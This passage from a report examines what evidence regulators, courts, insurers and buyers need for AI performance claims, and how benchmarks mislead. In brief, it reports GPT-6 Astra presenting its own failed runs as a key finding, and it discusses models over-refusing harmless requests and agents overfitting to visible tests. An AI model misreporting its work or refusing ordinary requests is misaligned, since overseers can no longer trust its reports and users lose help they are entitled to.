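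Both orders require "competent and reliable evidence" for future claims about performance. In the DoNotPay order, the FTC defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. Qualified people must have carried out the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The Workado order, as quoted by CyberScoop, requires the company to have the evidence when a claim "is first made, and each time such representation is made thereafter". The company therefore can't advertise a number first and commission the study later. If its foundation model changes after a study, that study may no longer support the claim.

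The definition is hard to apply to generative AI because professions have had little time to accept any method of testing it. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably call for information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC has also declined to prescribe a method. In response to public comments on the DoNotPay order, it said the order was sufficient "without specifically mandating testing and auditing".

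A dated test file that supports each claim as the company worded it would satisfy an enforcer of advertising law. A company whose contract summaries are right 80% of the time can lawfully advertise 80%, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the product would have to ask whether 80% is good enough. Advertising law also gives companies a reason to publish fewer numbers, because a vaguer claim needs less support. This incentive has limits, since Texas also objected to the phrase "highly accurate", which contains no number.

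### The investigations of 2026

The FTC's newest demands cover more than advertised accuracy. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

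The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and they do not mean that either company broke the law. Asking for incident records and marketing materials together lets the agency compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes a similar approach in 2023, when the agency asked OpenAI for every public statement about the "capabilities, accuracy, or validity" of its products and for any research into how consumers understood them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers.

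Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A company could not use a test score to answer a claim that it misled people about safety. It would need to show what it knew about harmful answers, how often they occurred and what it did about them. An average over millions of conversations would be poor evidence, because the harm may fall on a small group of users.

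### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Outside researchers can also test a claim before any enforcer does. *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2024 by Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, studied research tools that American lawyers were already buying. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on its own legal content. The tools looked up documents in the sellers' databases and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answer.

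The researchers fixed about 200 legal questions in advance. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned a particular state or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise, such as one asking why a judge dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. People with legal training marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support it.

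Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, a general model with no legal database, on about 43%. The databases evidently reduced hallucinations but were far from eliminating them. Most of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were also incomplete, so an answer without hallucinations was not necessarily useful.

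LexisNexis responded that its promise covered the linked citations, not every statement in an answer. The distinction is real but doesn't help lawyers much, because they can still be misled by a sentence whose link leads to a genuine case that doesn't support it. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask, while the Stanford group had rated 42% of the same tool's answers accurate. Both figures could be right. The researchers had chosen many questions because they were difficult, so their rates need not match those in daily practice. But they published their method, so critics could dispute the choice of questions, which is much harder to do with a company's summary of an internal test.

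The products have changed since 2024, and later tests have been more favourable to AI, though they did not repeat the Stanford experiment. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had law students complete legal tasks with and without AI. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, made about as many hallucination errors as those who worked without AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tools in the Stanford study improved. It does include a human baseline, which the Stanford study lacked. A law firm would need one to decide whether a 17% error rate is worse than its current practice.

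### Courts and proposed Rule 707

Courts must also decide whether to admit AI outputs as evidence. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver and wants to show the jury an AI system's estimate, from a dashcam video, that the car was going 52 miles an hour. If an engineer gives that estimate on the witness stand, Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

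Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if the cyclist's friend simply uploads the video and prints the answer. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents even a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four requirements of Rule 702 to AI evidence that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a version that the committee revised after public comment. This version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

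The committee's draft note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
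- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works

A high score on a public video benchmark would do little to show that the dashcam estimate meets the second test. The cyclist would need results from similar cameras, perhaps at night or in rain, where the true speeds were known. The third test can be hard for generative AI to meet, since the same prompt may produce an estimate of 52 one day and 44 the next.

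The draft note also says that if nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. An expert may overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Developers of large language models can't fully trace how an answer arose, so most of the argument over these models would probably be about the validation studies.

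None of this is in force. The comment period ended in February 2026, and in May the advisory committee decided not to recommend action and planned to have technology experts examine the revised draft in the autumn. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Furman reports that other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. The revised text would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule may never take effect; Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

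The draft is still a good guide to what a careful judge might ask, because an expert who relies on AI must already satisfy Rule 702. A court needs evidence about one output in one dispute, and it has to give the other side a fair chance to challenge that evidence. A regulator mostly cares about how a product performs across all its users, and can read a manufacturer's confidential file without showing it to others. A company could therefore have evidence that satisfies a regulator but that its customers could not use in court.

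### What insurers need to know

An insurer can cover an imperfect product as long as it can estimate the losses. A company might use a language model to write 50,000 letters a year to pension savers. If 0.2% of the letters contain a serious error, 5% of those errors lead to a claim and the average claim costs £20,000, the insurer should expect to pay about £100,000 a year. If it knows only that the error rate is between 0.1% and 0.6%, the expected cost could be anything from £50,000 to £300,000.

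Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. A clerk who misreads a rule creates a problem for one employer, but if an update to a foundation model introduces the same error, hundreds of policyholders may send it out in the same week. An insurer can't spread that risk by selling more policies to firms that use the same model.

One response from insurers is to exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. A business that relies on its existing policy to cover a chatbot's mistakes would need to check the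 wording at each renewal.

Other insurers sell cover that depends on testing. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018. It examines how a system has performed, estimates the chance that it will fall short of a promised level, and pays if it does. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a similar policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the insurer assessed it but later answered only 85% correctly, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

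Such a policy needs a starting measurement that both sides accept and a way to repeat it, or they will argue about whether performance fell. To set a price, the insurer also needs a record of past incidents and their cost, and some idea of how many of its customers depend on the same model. Regulators seldom need that last figure to approve a single product. An insurer can also make up for a dangerous product by charging more, which a regulator can't do. Insurance is therefore weak evidence of a product's quality unless the buyer knows what the insurer tested and how much it agreed to pay.

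### Buyers and the right to test

Buyers ask the narrowest question, whether a tool will work on their own documents with their own staff. The housing charity considering a tool that summarises leases, for example, could take 100 leases that its advisers have already reviewed, run them through the version on offer and count the termination clauses it misses. It could then time how long an adviser takes to correct each summary. If correcting a summary takes longer than writing one from scratch, the charity has no reason to buy the tool, even if its accuracy would satisfy a regulator.

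This evidence is modest by a regulator's standards. It need not cover tenants in other countries or kinds of lease that the charity never sees, and the charity may accept more errors if an adviser checks every summary. But the buyer also needs access before purchase, notice of changes to the model and permission to test again afterwards, none of which a supplier's test report can provide. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to seek contract terms that let them keep monitoring and evaluating the AI they buy.

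Some contracts, by contrast, forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Software companies have long used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published comparison in the 1980s displeased the database company Oracle. A supplier can also refuse access. Thomson Reuters declined to let the Stanford researchers use Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research until they had released results for another of its products.

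A ban on publishing test results is a poor way to protect suppliers, because each buyer then has to repeat the same work. If ten hospitals test a tool and three discover that it confuses two drugs, the other seven may never hear of it. Suppliers have a fair reason to be wary of publication, since a careless test can do lasting damage and a published error rate will stay online long after the company has fixed the fault. Instead of banning publication, a contract could require anyone who publishes results to name the version, describe the test cases and give the supplier a few weeks to reply.

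Terms that restrict outside testing may eventually hurt the supplier's own customers. Under the draft note to Rule 707, a judge would ask whether independent evaluators can access a system, for instance through research licences that are "meaningfully available". A customer who needed to rely on an output in court would then be worse off if nobody outside the supplier had been allowed to test the product.

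## What published benchmark results show and leave out

When a supplier won't allow outside testing, a buyer may have little evidence except the benchmark scores the developer published with the underlying model. Developers publish these scores mainly to show that a new model beats its predecessor and its rivals, and the scores are fairly good evidence of that. Regulators and buyers need to know how often a particular product will fail at a particular job, and how much harm those failures will do.

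### How to read one result

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model includes a typical comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. The times are useful because a model can sometimes score higher just by working longer. Anyone choosing between these two models learns that Astra is faster and does better on these tasks.

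OpenAI suggests updating customer records as one use for Astra. A company that wanted to hand this job to a product built on Astra would need several facts that the two percentages leave out:

- Configuration: which tools, instructions and settings surrounded the model, and whether the product has the same ones.
- Runs: whether the model tried each task once or several times, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt.
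- Uncertainty: how far the score might move if someone repeated the test with other tasks of the same kind.
- Grader: whether a program, a person or another model decided that a task was complete, and how often that grader was wrong.
- Exclusions: whether the testers dropped any tasks, for example because the task was faulty or the model refused it.
- Population: where the tasks came from, and how closely they resemble the company's own.
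- Kinds of error: what went wrong when Astra lost marks. Leaving a record unchanged is a nuisance, but overwriting the wrong customer's record could do real damage.

Developers put some of these details in footnotes or in a system card, a longer document that accompanies a model. But OpenAI doesn't know what this company's records look like, so it can't report whether the benchmark's population matches them.

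Another test in the same announcement shows how much configuration can matter. OpenAI measured how often models caused unintended consequences while operating a computer, and Astra did better than the other leading models. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI gave every model the same generic software and left out protections that users of its own products normally have, such as an automatic review of the model's actions. It also picked tasks that were likely to provoke misbehaviour. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a customer couldn't use the result to estimate how often the finished product will cause trouble, because the customer would have the protections and would mostly give the product ordinary tasks.

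### How much evaluation reports disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines how much context developers and outside evaluators give with their results. It scores 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, on nine items, each from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.86.

The reports scored highest on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on how much access the evaluators had to the model (0.35) and on who had chosen and paid them (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or payment.

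These omissions make the results hard to interpret. One outside group might spend a week with the public version of a model, while another spends three months with its safety filters switched off. If both report finding no serious problem, the second finding is much stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell without knowing how much time and access each group had.

The scores measure only how thoroughly each report described the testing, so a low score doesn't mean the testing was poor. Staufer and colleagues also chose the reports instead of sampling them at random, and all of them are now more than a year and a half old. Still, four Google DeepMind documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44. A company with a policy of secrecy would probably be more consistent, so some of the gaps in reporting may come from the lack of an agreed format. The researchers also examined 21 governance frameworks, including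 laws and companies' own safety policies, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. They interviewed ten experts, partly to refine their own reporting format.

Outside pressure can bring out more information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* began in 2023, when its team scored ten companies against 100 indicators of openness and let them contest the scores before publication. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 companies submitted their own reports for the second edition in 2024, and some of the information in them was new to the public. The index measures how open a developer is, so a company could disclose everything about a model that still does a customer's job badly.

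### How a good score can mislead

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 110 publications on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. Common complaints include leaked test questions, poor documentation and tests that measure something other than what their makers intended.

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in the training data and the model memorized all 30 answers. If it can answer 60% of questions outside its training data, it gets 42 of the other 70 right and scores 72%, but a buyer with new questions should expect 60%. Benchmark makers increase this risk when they reuse old material. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or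 human exams.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent leaked answers, and it also exposes solutions that work only on the examples an AI agent can see. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering tasks with some test cases visible, then scores their solutions on hidden cases. The three strongest models measured both ways would have scored 64 on the visible cases but got only 48 on the hidden ones. Although no answers had leaked, the agents' solutions often failed on cases they hadn't seen. The agents had expected a gap of only 5.5 points.

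The gap was small, at most 3.1 points, on five of the tasks where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source. It grew when the hidden cases tested something the visible ones didn't. A supplier that tunes its lease-summarising tool on 50 sample leases and reports its score on the same 50 will have the same problem, and it may believe the score is accurate.

A benchmark is *saturated* when most leading models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded four because the best model scored hardly better than the middling one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that high scores increasingly reflect easy and medium questions, while the work companies want done is often novel, ambiguous and high-stakes.

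Saturation, where most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, is a bigger problem for people who rank models than for regulators. A regulator doesn't need to know which product is best, and a test that nearly every model passes can still screen out the few that are dangerous. But the result applies only to what was tested. If the questions on a medical benchmark are mostly routine, a score of 98% is weak evidence of how well a model handles patients with three interacting conditions.

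The software that marks the answers can also change the result. Software that uses exact matching rejects "twelve tablets" if the stored answer is "12". Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some questions.

Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. On four benchmarks that score freely written answers by exact matching, the two sets of rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.25 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). On ten others, the average was 0.74. The likely reason for the difference is that HELM first showed each model a few worked examples, which also showed it how to format an answer. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these correlations are very rough. The explanation is still plausible, and it means that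 a developer can sometimes raise a score by improving only the format of the answers.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is said to measure. People disagree about what "reasoning" and "safety" mean, so construct validity is harder to achieve in tests of them than in a test of typing speed.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially revised a language model benchmark, selected from 46,114 that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most defined the quality being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only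 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles the awkward numbers in a real invoice.

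Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers academic papers, not the tables that companies publish. But companies take many of their benchmarks from such papers, and a weakness in the original test remains when a company adopts it.

Desai and colleagues tested construct validity by comparing how benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from a reasoning benchmark's. But benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. Benchmarks for reasoning and for general knowledge ranked models so similarly that the two kinds hardly seemed to measure separate abilities.

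The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also be bad at reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so when a buyer sees the score rise from one model to the next, the improvement may come from better reasoning, with no reduction in bias.

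Scoring format also affected model rankings more than it should have. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests tended to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same quality. It was especially strong among tests that use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers.

Some of these results could occur even if the tests are sound. A model that is better at nearly everything will do well on most tests of ability, whatever they measure. Safety has many aspects, so two sound tests of it could disagree. But a reader who sees a single safety score still can't assume that another safety test would support it. The study also found that one kind of ability, summarisation, stood apart from the rest, so the housing charity from earlier in this report would learn less than it might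 expect about lease summaries from a high reasoning score.

Some test results need to be read in pairs. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of *over-refusal*, which is declining harmless ones. A developer that reported only the first score could hide that its model is overcautious. This omission would be serious for a medical chatbot, because a patient who gets no answer may also be harmed.

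### Averages and rare errors

An overall benchmark score gives every question the same weight unless the benchmark's makers decide otherwise. Suppose a charity's tool summarises 1,000 leases, of which 900 are standard printed forms and 100 are old handwritten agreements. If it gets 99% of the printed leases right and 60% of the handwritten ones, it will score 95.1% overall. But an adviser who mostly sees tenants with handwritten leases can expect it to get about two in five of those leases wrong.

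An average can also hide how serious the errors are, since the same 95.1% could come from 49 misspelt street names or 49 missing eviction clauses. The maker of a general benchmark can't fully solve this, because a misspelt street name hardly matters to a tenant reading about her own flat but could matter a lot to a bailiff.

### Scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, two new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a "new standard for professional work".

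*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models, including the two that led the benchmark index, tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A top score across many benchmarks therefore did not mean that a model could do this organisation's work unaided.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round and explain the method. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a list of criteria that Epoch would use to judge a human employee, and the score is the share of those criteria that the model's work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in that round, at 65% each, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person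 had submitted it.

A figure of 65% can be worse than it sounds. In one small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if the rest of the work had been flawless, a reader who trusted that conclusion would have been misled.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do useful work. Benchmark makers usually set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, and they seldom compare results with what a competent person would do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark.

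Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and its staff judged the work by house standards, which include a preference for uncluttered charts. Other tests of professional work cover different jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, but rates it poorly at software engineering. A model can evidently be strong in one field and weak in another, so a buyer shouldn't simply replace a general benchmark with somebody else's test of "real work". GDPx excludes real estate by design, so it would be of limited help to the housing charity.

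Benchmark scores depend on the scoring rule as well as the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and counts a project only if human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best model managed 15.8% in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gap between 15.8% and 65% may come from the scoring rules. If a model meets 65% of the requirements on each of ten tasks, it averages 65% under Epoch's rule and 0% under a rule that counts only finished work. A buyer whose staff will correct every draft may care about the average, while one who plans to send the output straight to customers needs to know how often the work is finished.

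These numbers will quickly become outdated. By October, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt and staff had started using it for that step.

### The deployment cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on the usual measure and badly on something that mattered more. They sort the failures into three patterns:

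- Proxy displacement: people measure something convenient in place of what they want. About 40% of the programs that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote in one study had a known type of security weakness. The usual coding benchmarks check whether a program gives the right results, and an insecure program can do that perfectly well.
- Temporal collapse: people treat performance at one moment as a lasting ability. Students hand in more finished homework when they have a chatbot, but they may do no better in an exam without it.
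- Distributional concealment: a good average coexists with failures for particular groups or places. A teaching program may raise the average test score while weaker students gain much less than strong ones.

The collection is useful as a catalogue of things that can go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because the two researchers picked cases in which the benchmark and the outcome had diverged. The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Several of the systems aren't generative AI, including a hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. A few entries are closer to predictions than to observed failures, such as the suggestion that AI summaries weaken students' memory.

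Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure *utility*, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of the system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

The measured effect of an AI tool on a person's capability, such as the quality of her decisions or how much she remembers, depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a pharmacist answers 75% of dosing questions correctly before she gets an AI tool. A year later she answers 90% correctly with the tool but only 70% without it. The tool now adds 20 points to her score, but her unaided score is 5 points lower than it was a year earlier. A benchmark of the tool's answers would not measure either change.

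Regulators generally ask only whether a product is safe and does what its maker promises. A tool can pass that test even if its users slowly forget how to manage without it. But that loss of skill matters for safety when the regulator relies on the same users to catch the tool's mistakes.

### The case for benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks seldom want to abolish them. Mondal and Bhardwaj call good benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" for systems whose failures have real consequences. "Necessary" may be too strong, since a model with modest general benchmark scores can do one narrow job well.

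The first advantage of benchmarks is their low cost. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips for a study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, which is far less than dozens of hospital trials would cost. Epoch's staff, by contrast, had to grade the work by hand. Benchmarks are also comparable, because every model gets the same questions, and fairly repeatable, because others can rerun them under the same conditions.

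Benchmarks that are easy to rerun are particularly useful to a company that rents its model from a supplier. When the supplier changes the model, the company can quickly rerun a fixed set of questions and compare the results with earlier ones. A drop in scores would be a good reason to check for problems before customers are affected, though it wouldn't prove that they will be.

Benchmarks also work well for screening. The housing charity can't run a trial of 20 tools, but it could use public scores to discard the 15 that do badly on documents resembling a lease. A low score is often more informative than a high one, because a model that can't find the end date in a simple contract is unlikely to handle a complicated one. But a low score can also mean that the marking software rejected correct dates because of their format.

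Better design can also fix some of the faults. Keeping questions hidden and replacing them regularly reduces contamination, and harder questions delay saturation. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, passed the same kind of validity test that BBQ had failed. Desai and colleagues found that its rankings matched those from other over-refusal tests much better than those from tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

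These advantages help explain why the FDA is considering laboratory benchmarks as a step before clinical confirmation. If all makers of triage chatbots had to test them on the same cases, with the same definition of a missed emergency, reviewers could compare products directly. Makers could no longer each choose a flattering measure, which the AI Act gives them some room to do.

A shared benchmark would need a custodian to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, because manufacturers would have an incentive to tune their products to it. It would also have to test finished products rather than the models inside them. It still couldn't show how a chatbot performs in a clinic where half the patients describe their symptoms in a second language, so the clinical step would remain necessary.

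### What a benchmark report answers

The questions below come from the rules, court proposals and contracts described earlier. The middle column describes a typical benchmark report, though some reports are better.

| Question | Answer in a typical benchmark report | What the person deciding still needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | A broad ability, such as reasoning or coding | The task, users, inputs and setting |
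| Did the testers use the product on offer? | Often only the model, inside test software | Results for the full configuration |
| What result counts as good enough? | None; the scores rank models | An acceptance criterion fixed before testing |
| Do the test cases resemble real use? | Seldom; fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks | Cases drawn from the intended use, with results for each important group |
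| Could the developer or the model have seen the cases? | Sometimes clear, if the benchmark keeps its cases hidden | Evidence that the cases stayed separate from training and tuning |
| How sure is the result? | Usually a single percentage | The number of cases and runs, and a range |
| How serious are the errors? | Usually unknown, because the score counts them alike | A separate count of severe errors, with a definition |
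| Does it do as well as the people it would replace? | Known for about a third of benchmarks, which include a human baseline | The same test for the staff who do the job now |
| Will human reviewers catch its mistakes? | No answer | A trial with reviewers under normal time pressure |
| Will it still work after an update? | Only for the version tested, though anyone with access can rerun the test | Notice of changes, repeat tests and monitoring |
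| Who did the testing, and who paid? | Seldom stated; 17 of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read gave no information about selection or payment | The evaluators' names, funding and access to the system |

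## Turning "good output" into a claim that can be tested

A company that sells a tool for writing hospital discharge summaries might promise "high-quality drafts". Nobody can test that promise until the company says which patients the tool is for, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes are too many. It also has to decide what to compare the drafts with, since two good doctors would summarise the same stay differently.

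When a patient goes home, the hospital sends their family doctor a discharge summary, which gives the diagnosis, the treatment, the current medicines and any tests still to come. The family doctor may have little other information to work from. Suppose a company has built a tool that drafts these summaries from the clinical notes of patients on adult general wards. A hospital doctor then checks, corrects and signs each draft.

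### What the tool is for

The FDA noted in a 2024 presentation that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define a product's intended use. Its outside advisers generally agreed that year that a description should include specific use cases, the care environment, whether and how a human is meant to be involved, and the expertise the user needs.

For the discharge tool, the statement might read: "The tool drafts discharge summaries for adults leaving general wards, from notes in the hospital's electronic record. A ward doctor checks and signs every draft. The tool is not for children, maternity patients or patients leaving intensive care. It reports only what clinicians have recorded or decided."

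The last sentence rules out a mistake that is easy to overlook. If a draft tells the family doctor to repeat a blood test in two weeks when nobody ordered one, the tool has exceeded its intended use, even if the test is a good idea. The family doctor would assume a hospital doctor had asked for it.

A company can make any test easier by narrowing the intended use. If it excluded patients who take more than ten medicines, the tool's error rate would probably fall, but general wards have many such patients and busy doctors would probably use the tool for them anyway. A hospital should therefore check that its staff can keep to the stated limits. The software can enforce some of them, for instance by blocking a summary for a 15-year-old.

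The tool may not need the FDA's approval. Innolitics thinks a documentation tool is "possibly not" a medical device under the agency's paper. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI products now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies keeping to administrative tasks until the rules are clearer. A wrong dose in a summary is just as dangerous when the tool is classed as administrative, so a hospital would want much the same evidence either way.

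### Which errors matter most

The tool can omit information, invent it, distort it or present old information as current. Sorting errors into these categories helps developers find causes, but it is a poor guide to harm. The tool might omit a vitamin tablet, which hardly matters, or a blood thinner, which could lead to a stroke. The company therefore needs a second scale that rates errors by what could happen to the patient.

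| Severity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No competent doctor would treat the patient differently | The draft misspells the name of the ward |
| Could change care | A doctor relying on the summary might start, stop, delay or alter treatment, tests or follow-up | The draft omits a blood test due in two weeks |
| Severe | The change in care could plausibly kill the patient or cause lasting harm | The draft omits a life-threatening penicillin allergy |

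A severe error is also an error that could change care, so it counts in both totals.

The word "could" needs limits, because a reviewer can imagine a way for almost any mistake to cause serious harm. The company might set those limits with examples written in advance, such as a rule that a wrong discharge date is minor unless a course of treatment runs from that date. Reviewers will still meet cases the examples don't cover, but they will have fewer to argue about.

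It also matters whether the company counts faulty statements or faulty summaries. Suppose each summary contains 40 statements and 99.9% of all statements are correct. If errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. The company could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy while about one patient in 25 went home with a faulty summary. Counting summaries is better here because each patient gets only one.

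### What the FDA would test besides accuracy

The FDA's August 2026 paper gives a checklist of problems other than false statements. The agency calls its approach "competency-based" because it borrows from how the medical profession assesses doctors. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes an earlier, similar proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Since nobody could test every possible interaction in advance, they suggested exams, supervised practice and regular recertification.

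The paper lists ten elements for laboratory testing, divided into four groups. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the first three groups are the baseline and the fourth applies only to agentic devices. Manufacturers would choose the elements that suit the device's intended use and risk. The middle column below follows Innolitics' account of the paper, and the last column gives examples of what a plain accuracy score can miss.

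| Group and element | What testers would probe | What an accuracy score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates as a case develops; whether it reassures too readily; too little and too much escalation | A correct warning that comes too late |
| Safety: staying within scope | Attempts to trick or pressure the device; long conversations that wander; refusal of proper requests | Behaviour on requests that the test never included |
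| Safety: calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | The difference between a confident error and an admitted doubt |
| Clinical proficiency: knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Advice that is right for most patients but wrong in pregnancy |
| Clinical proficiency: gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early | Whether the device notices that a fact is missing, if the test supplies them all |
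| Clinical proficiency: quantities and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values | The size of a numerical error |
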